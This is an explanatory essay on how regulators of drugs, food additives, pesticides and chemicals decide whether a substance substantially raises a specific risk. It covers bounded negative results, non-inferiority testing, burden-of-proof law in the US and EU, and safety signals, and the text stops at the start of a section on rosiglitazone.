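# How regulators show that a substance does not substantially raise a specific risk

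## What can and cannot be shown about the absence of harm

Regulators of medicines, vaccines, food additives, pesticides and industrial chemicals often have to decide whether a substance raises the risk of a particular harm, such as heart attacks in people taking a diabetes drug or the loss of honeybees near a sprayed field. A study can show that any increase in risk is smaller than a stated size, but not that it is exactly zero. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) have asked companies for such findings.

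A finding that a substance does not substantially raise a risk is a bounded negative result. An invented example might read: "Among adults with type 2 diabetes who took the drug for about two years, any increase in heart attacks was below 30%, at 97.5% confidence." The 30% is the margin, the smallest increase in risk that the regulator judges unacceptable. The regulator sets the margin before the study starts, and the data must then rule out an increase of that size.

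### Hazard, risk and the size of an increase

A hazard is a capacity to do harm, and risk is how often that harm happens at a given exposure. Caustic soda is a hazard wherever it is, but it poses a risk only to people who might touch or swallow it.

Suppose that 10,000 people take a new drug for a year while 10,000 similar people take a placebo, and that 30 people in the drug group and 20 in the placebo group have a heart attack. Each group contributes 10,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), so the rates are 3 and 2 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. Dividing the drug group's rate by the placebo group's gives the relative risk, 1.5. Subtracting the placebo group's rate from the drug group's gives the excess risk, 1 heart attack per 1,000 person-years. Many trials instead report a hazard ratio, which also compares the two groups but takes account of when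 the events happen.

A large relative risk can go with a small excess risk, and a small relative risk with a large excess. *Identifying and Addressing Safety Signals in Clinical Trials* (Fleming, 2013) compares several drugs. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, raises the rate of a rare brain infection about a thousandfold. The background rate is about one case per million person-years, so the excess is roughly 1 case per 1,000 person-years. COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers, raise the combined rate of cardiovascular death, stroke and heart attack by half, but the background rate is 10 per 1,000 person-years, so the excess is 5 per 1,000. Doubling the rate of the brain infection would add one case per million person-years, so a margin stated only as a ratio means little without the background rate.

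The ten additional heart attacks in the invented trial might be due to chance. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. The interval for a relative risk is usually calculated from its logarithm, which here has a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of √(1/30 + 1/20), or 0.289. Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from the logarithm gives a factor of 1.76, so the 95% interval runs from 1.5 ÷ 1.76 to 1.5 × 1.76, or from 0.85 to 2.64. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true relative risk.

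The important number for safety is the upper confidence limit, 2.64, the largest true increase compatible with the data at the chosen confidence level. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end alone is a 97.5% confidence limit.

### Why "not statistically significant" does not mean safe

By convention, a result is statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the substance had no effect. In practice, a result is not significant when the 95% interval includes a relative risk of 1, as it does in the invented trial. The data from that trial are still compatible with a drug that more than doubles heart attacks, so the lack of significance does not show that the drug doesn't cause them.

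Two further invented studies, one small and one large, both find a relative risk of exactly 1.0. The small study has 16 heart attacks in each group and an interval from 0.5 to 2.0. The large study has about 3,100 in each group and an interval from 0.95 to 1.05. The P value is 1 in both, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. With a background rate of 2 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, the small study is compatible with up to 2 extra heart attacks per 1,000 person-years and the large one with up to 0.1. Only the large study is evidence that a substantial harm is absent, because the small one provides too little evidence to tell.

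*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they were looking for existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The paper also discusses 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five had statistically significant results, but pooling all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Treating the other 19 as evidence of no effect would have meant overlooking a treatment that saves lives. A trial with too few patients can fail to detect an increase in deaths for the same reason.

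The habit persists partly because researchers call a study without a significant finding "negative". The European Environment Agency warns that readers then take the study as evidence that the hazard is absent. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) explains that a P value above 0.05 can accompany either a clinically negligible effect or an inconclusive study, and that only the position and width of the confidence interval distinguish the two.

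Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, points out that under the usual tests a smaller group makes a claim of "safety" more likely. This gives a company that wants a clean result a perverse incentive to run a small, noisy experiment.

### When nobody has had the event

Sometimes a study records no case of the harm at all. Even then the data set a limit on the risk, and the limit takes three lines to derive. Let *p* be the true chance that a patient has the event. One patient escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent patients all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

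(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it for more than 30 patients. Even with 20 patients, it gives 15%, close to the exact answer of 14%.

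For 97.5% confidence, the limit becomes about 3.7/*n*, because 0.025 replaces 0.05. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no events in 17 patients would be 0.8¹⁷, or 2.25%, so 17 event-free patients exclude a rate of 20%. Excluding a rate of 5% takes 72 event-free patients, since 0.95⁷² is 2.49%. Fleming uses these figures to show how little early drug trials can exclude.

| Patients without an event | Upper limit, 95% confidence | Upper limit, 97.5% confidence |
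|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| 23 | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| 35 | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| 72 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death. The upper limits on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

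The rule can also be used in reverse to estimate how many people a study needs. Beasley and Tamura note in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards* that investigators must observe 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000. If they observed 1,000 people, they would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

However, the rule gives an upper limit on how often the event happens from any cause, so it helps mainly with events that almost never happen without the substance. People with diabetes have heart attacks anyway, so a study of that risk needs a comparison group. The simple formula also applies only when no events have occurred. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that combining several of these limits compounds their conservatism, making the total more conservative than the 5% level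 implies.

No number of healthy patients can establish that a risk does not exist, because 3/*n* stays above zero however large *n* becomes. In this sense it is true that you cannot prove a negative, and Altman and Bland write that "we can never prove the absence of a relation". But data can support or contradict a claim that a risk is below a given size. For example, 3,000 event-free patients support, at 95% confidence, the claim that a rate is below 1 in 1,000. Medical reviewers already reason this way about treatments that do not work. Martin Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, explains that when a large body of evidence shows no detectable difference, reviewers can conclude that any effect is trivially small and that further studies are unnecessary.

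### Turning the test round

An ordinary significance test assumes that the substance has no effect unless the data show otherwise. The analyst limits the chance of a false alarm, usually to 5%. The chance of missing a real harm depends on the size of the study and how variable the measurements are. In many toxicology experiments, nobody has calculated that chance.

A test for safety starts from the assumption that the substance is unacceptably harmful. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) gives the standard notation, in which RR is the true relative risk and *M* the margin:

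H₀: RR ≥ *M*, against H₁: RR < *M*

The analyst rejects H₀, the starting assumption, only if the upper confidence limit lies below *M*. The test now directly controls the risk of false assurance, which means declaring a substance acceptable when its true risk is at or above the margin. This is a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test is similar but has a limit on both sides. Regulators may require an equivalence test to show that a generic drug behaves like the brand-name original (Trebach, Graebner and Su, 2026, *Evidence-Based Toxicology*). Environmental scientists often use "equivalence" for the one-sided version too.

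The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Here are the invented studies again, with one more added and an illustrative margin of 1.3.

| Relative risk (95% interval) | Ordinary test | Safety test, margin 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (0.85 to 2.64) | No significant increase | Fails |
| 1.0 (0.5 to 2.0) | No significant increase | Fails |
| 1.0 (0.95 to 1.05) | No significant increase | Passes |
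| 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) | Significant increase | Passes |

The added study, in the bottom row, follows an example from the Institute of Medicine. One observer may take a 4% increase as strong evidence of some excess risk, while another may take it as strong evidence against a 10% increase. Both are right because they are answering different questions, and they will keep disagreeing until they settle which question the regulator has to answer.

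Toxicologists call the two approaches proof of hazard and proof of safety. Irwin Bross argued in 1985 that proof of safety is much harder, Millard took up the contrast in 1987, and Hauschke, Kieser and Hothorn developed a proof of safety for the ratio of two group averages in 1999. Hothorn observed in a later review that standard toxicity tests aim to prove harmlessness but generally use the statistics of proof of hazard. He objected mainly that these tests directly control the less important error. He pointed to one exception, a US Environmental Protection Agency test for toxicity in water samples, which requires exposed organisms to perform at least 75% or 80% as well as the controls. In medicine, Fleming takes the same position without using the toxicologists' terms. He argues that an interval that includes 1 does not establish safety, because the data must exclude the threshold of unacceptable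 risk, and he sets the chance of false assurance at 2.5%.

Reversing the test's starting assumption, from no harm to harm, requires more data. In *Assessing impacts of dredge spoil disposal using equivalence tests*, Cole and McBride (2004) applied both kinds of test to the sea floor off New Plymouth, New Zealand, where a trial had dumped 47,000 cubic metres of sand. They compared six reef sites in the path of the sand with six distant ones. Neither test could reject its starting assumption, so the survey proved neither harm nor safety. They calculated that even if the sand had almost no effect, a survey would need 60 sites in each group for a 70% chance of proving safety, and 80 for an 87% chance. They also found that the ordinary test misses important effects when there are few samples and detects trivial ones when there are very many. With the reversed test, more data make it easier to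 prove that a harmless substance is safe, without weakening the protection against a harmful one.

Reversing the test means that an uninformative study favours the public instead of the producer. *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, a paper on genetically modified crops, describes this as the main advantage because it gives anyone who wants to demonstrate safety a reason to run a large and careful experiment.

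EFSA's rules for bees are an example of this change and the argument it provoked. In 2013 the agency asked for field studies with enough power to detect a 7% loss of adult bees per colony. (Power is the chance that a study reaches the correct conclusion if the truth is as its planners assumed.) *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that none of 63 field and semi-field studies of neonicotinoid insecticides met that standard, and that fewer than 27% could have detected a loss of more than 35%. In 2023 EFSA reversed the starting assumption in its non-binding *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*. Field studies now start from the assumption that the pesticide harms bees, because a product reaches them only after simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk. To count as low risk,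 the product must be shown to reduce colony size by less than 10%, and the test allows a 20% chance of wrongly passing a product that reduces it by exactly 10%.

Hotopp and colleagues, a group of risk assessors from government and industry, objected in 2024 that the new test fails too many harmless products. To allow for natural variation, they proposed measuring the loss from the lower end of the confidence interval around the control colonies rather than from the control average. Wintermantel and colleagues simulated both versions 5,000 times for each scenario. With six sites per group, which is typical of current practice, the proposed version passed half of the pesticides that truly cut colonies by 12%. It passed more harmless products only because it was more lenient towards all products. To match EFSA's protection, it would need a nominal error rate of about 2% instead of 20%. It also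 favours imprecise studies, because noisier control colonies make it easier for a product to pass.

The objectors were right that small studies rarely pass EFSA's test. In the simulations, a study needs about nine sites per group if the pesticide has no effect, and about 34 if it reduces colonies by 5%. Balancing the colonies by initial size lowers these numbers to six or seven and about 25.

### The four parts of a bounded negative result

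Every bounded negative result has four parts: an outcome, a margin, a population with its exposure, and a level of confidence. If any one is missing, the claim has no definite meaning. Each part also limits what the result can rule out.

In the diabetes example, the outcome is heart attacks, so the result has no bearing on liver damage or cancer. A drug can meet the standard for one harm and fail to meet it for another.

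If the data exclude only increases in risk above a margin of 30%, the substance may still raise the risk by 10% or 20%. Even a small risk can affect many people when a substance is widely used. Beasley and Tamura calculate that a reaction in 1 person in 1,000 would affect 20,000 people if 20 million took the drug. How large a margin a regulator can accept depends on the substance's benefits.

Population and exposure cover who took the substance, how much, for how long and alongside what else. Senn (1993) remarks that a drug may be highly toxic in combination with another medicine, and a trial whose protocol forbids the combination will not reveal this. Some reactions appear within days of the first dose and others only after years of exposure, so a two-year study cannot put an upper limit on the risk of a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

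At 97.5% confidence, a substance whose true risk is exactly at the margin will pass one time in 40, and under EFSA's bee guidance one time in five. Substances well beyond the margin pass far less often. None of these figures is the probability that a particular substance is safe, which also depends on what was known beforehand. The Institute of Medicine illustrates this with a trial that links a drug to a new side effect at P = 0.03. If experts had put the chance that the drug causes the side effect at 1% before the trial, the result would raise it to 10% at most. If they had put it at 25%, the result could raise it to as high as 78%.

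The confidence level also accounts only for random error. A trial in which patients stop taking their tablets, or doctors fail to record heart attacks, can produce a narrow interval around 1 even if the drug is harmful. Senn describes the difficulty as a paradox. A trial that finds a difference between treatments thereby proves that it could detect one, but when a trial finds two treatments alike, the evidence that it would have detected a harm has to come from something other than its result.

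## What the law requires to be shown, and who must show it

When a study is too small to rule out a serious harm, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The substance stays in use if the regulator has the burden, but if the company has it, the company cannot sell the substance until it has better evidence. American law places the burden differently for different products, and the statutes also differ in how much proof they require and whether a substance's benefits can justify its risks.

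### Medicines

Since 1938, federal law has required manufacturers to show that their drugs are safe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018). The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, had no such requirement. In 1962, after the tranquilizer thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects in Europe, Congress also required manufacturers to show that their drugs work.

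Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse a drug if the company's tests show that it is unsafe or "do not show that such drug is safe" for the use on the label. Inadequate testing and insufficient information are separate grounds for refusal, so an inconclusive study counts against the applicant.

The FDA also considers whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the statute requires a structured framework for comparing them. A risk of heart damage that doctors would accept in a drug for a fatal cancer would be unacceptable in one for hay fever, which is one reason numerical margins differ between drugs.

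### Food additives and pesticide residues

A company that wants to use a new food additive must petition the FDA. Under the U.S. Code, the agency cannot approve the additive unless the data establish that its use will be safe. FDA regulations define a substance as safe when competent scientists are reasonably certain that its intended use does no harm (eCFR, *Definitions*). According to the same definitions, science cannot establish with complete certainty that a substance is absolutely harmless.

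No statute sets a percentage for "reasonable certainty". In *Review of the standards of proof (of safety)*, Burdock (2024), an industry consultant, places it above "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil courts, and below "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard. Burdock also quotes a 1958 congressional report that rejected any need for proof "beyond any possible doubt".

The FDA considers how much of the additive people will eat, what related substances are already in their diet, and what safety factors experts apply to animal data. The legal scholar Richard Merrill notes that the FDA gives no weight to an additive's economic benefits. However, if the FDA has to cap the amount in food, the company must show that the additive has its intended technical effect, and the cap cannot be higher than the amount needed for that effect.

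A stricter rule, the Delaney clause, applies to cancer. No additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause applies regardless of the dose or the size of the risk, so such an additive could not count as safe even if a study excluded all but a minute risk to people. The only exception is for animal feed ingredients that do not harm the animals and leave no detectable residue in meat, milk or eggs.

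In 2018 the FDA withdrew its permission for several artificial flavours because extremely high doses had caused cancer in rodents. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* reports that the agency's own risk assessments had found no risk to public health. In January 2025 the FDA applied a matching clause for colour additives to the dye Red No. 3. High doses had caused tumours in male rats, although the agency said the available evidence did not support claims of a risk to people.

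Regulators used to weigh risks against benefits for pesticide residues on raw crops but treat residues in processed food as additives, as the National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* explains. A 1996 law took all residues out of the Delaney clause and placed them under a single standard. The U.S. Code now requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from all exposures to the residue combined. For harms that have a safe threshold, the EPA must add a tenfold margin for infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe.

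The EPA may consider a pesticide's benefits only when it cannot identify a harmless level of residue. It may then keep an existing limit in force if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk or prevents a significant disruption of the food supply. The yearly risk may be up to ten times the normal yearly allowance, but the lifetime risk may be no more than twice the normal lifetime allowance, which for cancer is usually about one in a million. The EPA must check after five years that the justification still holds.

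### When companies judge safety themselves

The food additive law exempts substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Qualified experts must agree that the substance is safe, based on scientific evidence or common use in food before 1958. GRAS substances must meet the same standard of reasonable certainty as food additives, but a company may decide for itself that a substance is GRAS without telling the FDA.

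Under the law, a lack of evidence of harm is not enough to show that a substance is safe. Burdock describes a 1985 case in which a court rejected a drinks company's argument that potassium nitrate was safe because there was no evidence that it was unsafe. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described a different rule at his confirmation hearing as health secretary in January 2025, when he complained that GRAS treats any new chemical as "innocent until proven guilty" (JD Supra, *FDA's Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*). But the FDA can hardly challenge a conclusion that it has never seen. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the agency cites tara flour and caffeinated alcoholic drinks as cases it learned about only after the products were on sale or people had reported ill effects.

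In August 2026 the FDA proposed a remedy in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), which is open for comment until December 9. Companies would have to notify the FDA of their GRAS conclusions, with some exceptions, but could sell the substance before and during the agency's review. For substances already on the market, a short notice that doesn't explain why the substance is safe would be enough. Covington notes that failing to notify would not in itself make a food unlawful. The FDA would consider the failure when choosing which substances to review. The proposal may not survive in court. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More* predicts a legal challenge, because the FDA acknowledged in 2016 that it had no express authority to require such notices.

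Cosmetics companies also judge safety themselves. A 1975 rule required "adequate substantiation" of safety without defining the term, and a company without that evidence could still sell its product with a label warning that its safety had not been determined. The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 requires evidence that qualified experts consider sufficient for a reasonable certainty of safety. In Burdock's view, this raises cosmetics to the standard for food ingredients. However, the company keeps the evidence in its own files and does not need the FDA's approval before selling the product. The FDA also may not treat a cosmetic as harmful solely because it causes minor, passing reactions in some users.

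### Unreasonable risk and significant risk

Before a company can sell a pesticide, the EPA must register it. By law, the agency must first be satisfied that the product will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a phrase that includes risks to people and takes account of economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. Shistar (2015), in *Precaution*, an article for the campaign group Beyond Pesticides, argues that in practice the agency registers pesticides unless tests demonstrate harm.

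Shistar's main evidence is that the EPA looks for statistically significant effects in animal tests but sets no minimum for the tests' statistical power. The EPA's guidelines start with 50 animals per group and allow the number to fall to 13 by the end of the test. Shistar calculates that groups of 13 would give less than an 80% chance of detecting a rise in tumours from 10% of animals to 50%. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because pathologists also examine animals that die during the test.

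For industrial chemicals already in use, the burden is on the EPA to show an unreasonable risk. The original law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, also required the agency to weigh costs and choose the least burdensome restriction, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of its asbestos ban on those grounds. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA has had to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, which it considers only when choosing restrictions. For a new chemical, the EPA must make a finding before manufacture begins and must restrict the chemical if it has too little information, whereas the same lack of information can leave an existing chemical on the market.

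The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace exposure limits. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA had not found that 10 parts per million caused leukaemia. Its policy was to presume that any exposure to a carcinogen was unsafe unless there was clear proof of a safe level, and to set the lowest feasible limit.

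In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA must first find a significant risk. They rejected the cancer policy because it made industry prove that a safe level existed. Three of them added that OSHA must show that a significant risk is at least more likely than not.

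The three justices said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour. They left OSHA to draw the line between the two. They did not require anything close to scientific certainty, and they allowed the agency to err towards overprotection if reputable scientific opinion supported its assumptions.

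Benzene might have met that standard. According to industry testimony, existing exposures caused at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 death per 90,000 workers a year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is half the risk in the petrol example. OSHA lost because it had never found that the risk was significant. In 1987 it set the limit at 1 part per million again, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in 1981, in a case about cotton dust, that once OSHA has shown a significant risk, the limit only has to be feasible and OSHA does not have to weigh costs against benefits.

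### The precautionary principle in Europe

European law allows authorities to act on weaker evidence of harm under the precautionary principle, which has been part of the European treaties since the early 1990s. The principle has several versions. Adelman's *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, the 1998 Wingspread Statement by a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

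The leading European case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. The European Union banned this use in 1998 because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people and make related human medicines useless, although its own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer Animal Health, sued, but in 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to the European Court of Justice, the judge's reasons were that resistance in human medicine could not "be ruled out" and that the consequences would be very serious.

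In 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld the ban and, according to the UN environment agency, UNEP, rejected all of Pfizer's claims. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes the two limits the judgment set. Authorities do not have to prove conclusively that a risk is real or how serious it would be, but they cannot act on "mere conjecture". The court also ruled out a demand for zero risk, which would let an authority ban anything, since nobody can prove that a feed additive carries no present or future risk.

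Under both the benzene and Pfizer judgments, safety does not mean zero risk and a regulator needs some evidence before it acts, but the amount of evidence differs. Pfizer requires scientific support for a risk, even if the risk's existence is still uncertain, while the three American justices wanted a significant risk to be more likely than not.

### One inconclusive study under different laws

Suppose a company makes a solvent with several possible uses, and the only evidence on heart attacks is the small hypothetical study described earlier, which found no sign of harm but could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

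| Use of the solvent | Who must show what | Do benefits count? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Company: safe for the labelled use | Yes | Refusal, unless large benefits justify the uncertainty |
| Food additive | Company: reasonable certainty of no harm | No | Refusal |
| GRAS ingredient or cosmetic | Company: reasonable certainty, by its own assessment | No | Unlawful to sell, but the FDA may not find out |
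| New industrial chemical | EPA must make a finding before manufacture | Not in judging the risk | Restrictions until there are better data |
| Existing industrial chemical | EPA: unreasonable risk | Not in judging the risk | Stays on the market |
| Workplace exposure | OSHA: significant risk | No, but limits must be feasible | No new limit |

Every row has the same solvent and study. Where the law lets a product stay on sale until someone proves harm, the company also has a reason not to pay for a larger study.

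The level of proof matters as well as who must provide it. In the first invented trial, the difference between 30 heart attacks and 20 was not statistically significant. But an analyst with no prior reason to expect harm or benefit would calculate from these results that the drug has about a 92% probability of raising the risk at least slightly. A regulator that only had to show that an increase was more likely than not could accept that the drug raises the risk, but it would still have to show that the increase was large enough to matter.

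### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that deciding how much evidence is enough requires a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this reasoning the argument from inductive risk.

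The argument can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a substance is unacceptably harmful, *A* the cost of false assurance and *R* the cost of rejecting an acceptable substance. Approval has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *R*, so *p* < *R*/(*A* + *R*)

If approving an unacceptably harmful substance is 19 times as bad as rejecting an acceptable one, the regulator should approve only when *p*, the probability that the substance is unacceptably harmful, is below 5%. For an inessential food dye, the ratio might be 99 to 1, which would lower the threshold to 1%. For the only drug against a fatal disease, the two errors might be equally bad, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The regulator would then approve a substance with a *p* of 3% as the drug but reject it as the dye.

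In 1978 the economist Talbot Page applied similar reasoning to toxic chemicals, arguing that wrongly clearing a dangerous chemical usually does much more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one, yet ordinary significance tests limit the chance of the second error. Adelman accepts that this is sometimes true but notes that overregulation can do more harm than underregulation.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. The same finding may also serve several decisions that need different thresholds. For example, a mistake about whether a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus matters more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals. In the calculation above, scientists would supply *p* and regulators would supply *A* and *R*.

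Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. Jeffrey answered that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas replied more practically in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Classing a borderline growth as cancer rather than benign makes a false alarm more likely and false assurance less likely. A regulator who receives only the final probability cannot undo that choice.

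Defenders of Jeffrey's position answer that scientists can report the results under both readings. This works for one or two disputed choices, but a long animal study involves dozens, which soon produce too many combinations to report. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore suits the final decision better than the work leading up to it. For some of the earlier choices, an agency can set a rule before anyone has seen the data, as EFSA did when it fixed the error rate for bee studies at 20%. This makes the value judgement public and the people who make it answerable for it.

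## How the harm to be tested is chosen

A medicine could cause thousands of harms, and no company could run a large trial for each one. Regulators therefore begin with signals, which are first indications, from any source, that a substance may cause a particular harm. Only a few signals justify a study large enough to rule out a stated increase in risk.

### Where signals come from

Some signals begin as case reports. In the United States, doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to the FDA on a MedWatch form. The Institute of Medicine describes the case of trovafloxacin, an antibiotic that went on sale in early 1998. None of the 7,000 patients in its trials had serious liver problems, but by the rule of three that excludes only rates above about 1 in 2,300. Within seven months of approving the drug, the FDA had more than 100 reports of liver damage, and some patients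 had needed transplants or died. The agency later restricted the drug to hospital patients with infections that threatened life or limb.

Case reports work best when the harm almost never happens without the drug. Fleming notes that three cases of a rare brain infection among several thousand patients were enough to raise concern about natalizumab. If 5,000 people took the drug for a year and it did not affect their risk of the infection, the expected number of cases would be 0.005, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 50 million.

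Doctors' reports are much worse at revealing an increase in heart attacks among people with diabetes. A doctor with 100 diabetic patients might see two cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or strokes a year. If a drug raised the rate by half, the doctor would see three and would have no reason to blame the drug. *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies* (Goldfine, 2008) adds that doctors report only some of the cases they see and that the reports include no comparison group.

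In a clinical trial, an imbalance between the treatment and comparison groups can be a sign of harm. Trials of the diabetes drug muraglitazar unexpectedly showed more cardiovascular deaths among treated patients, and the FDA never approved it. But most trials of diabetes drugs were too small to show such an imbalance reliably. Patrick Archdeacon presented the heart data from several approvals before 2008 at an FDA meeting that his colleague Chong opened (*Introductory Remarks*, 2018). In the main trials of sitagliptin, 9 of 1,564 patients on the drug had a serious heart problem, against 3 of 778 in the comparison groups. The relative risk is 1.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.5, so the data were compatible with either a large reduction in risk or a fivefold increase.

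A drug's mechanism can suggest a harm before anyone has seen a case. COX-2 inhibitors can raise blood pressure, and some antipsychotics increase weight and cholesterol, so both might cause heart disease. Ziprasidone, another antipsychotic, alters the heart's electrical rhythm. Fleming lists this as a concern but puts question marks for the background rate and the relative risk, because nobody can tell from a mechanism how often the harm will happen.

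Regulators also look for harms already seen in related drugs. In 1970 a trial found that patients taking the diabetes drug tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. The FDA's rules require a special warning on all drugs in tolbutamide's class. After two COX-2 inhibitors left the market because of heart risks, a third, celecoxib, stayed on sale on condition that its maker run a large safety trial.

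Health records can reveal harms that trials have missed. Trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery, had suggested that it did not increase the risk of kidney failure, but a 2006 study of patients treated in ordinary practice linked it to twice the risk. Such a link can arise even if a drug is harmless, because the patients who receive it may be sicker than those who do not.

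### Which signals to pursue

A regulator deciding whether to pursue a signal needs a rough idea of how many people the substance might harm:

extra cases per year = people exposed × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

Fleming gives rough estimates from 2013 for natalizumab, the COX-2 inhibitors and several other products. Later evidence has changed some of them.

| Substance | Harm | Background rate per 1,000 person-years | Relative risk | Extra cases per 1,000 person-years |
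|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muraglitazar, rosiglitazone (diabetes) | Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 20 | 1.5 to 2 | 10 to 20 |
| COX-2 inhibitors (pain) | Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Ezetimibe with simvastatin (cholesterol) | Death from cancer | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Salmeterol (asthma) | Death from asthma | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Rotavirus vaccine | Intussusception, a form of bowel blockage | 0.1 | Over 10 | Over 1 |
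| Natalizumab (multiple sclerosis) | Rare brain infection | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

If a million people took a COX-2 inhibitor for a year, the drug would cause about 5,000 extra cases of harm. Fleming argues that harms like this need large randomised trials, because case reports and health records cannot reliably distinguish a small increase in risk from none. Case reports and health records may be enough for the rotavirus vaccine, because they can detect a tenfold increase in intussusception. They do not need to detect a doubling, because it would add only 1 case per 10,000 person-years and the vaccine's benefits would outweigh that.

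The choice also depends on how severe the harm would be and how much the drug helps. Patients may accept a risk of nausea from a painkiller but not the same risk of a fatal stroke. The balance of benefit and risk is easiest to upset when a company has shown only that a drug improves a laboratory marker, such as blood sugar, and not that patients live longer or have fewer complications. Even an uncertain signal of heart attacks can then put the case for the drug in doubt.

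### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, makes the body more responsive to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Lowering HbA1c helps protect the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but trials had not shown that it prevents heart attacks. Most people with diabetes die of heart disease or stroke.

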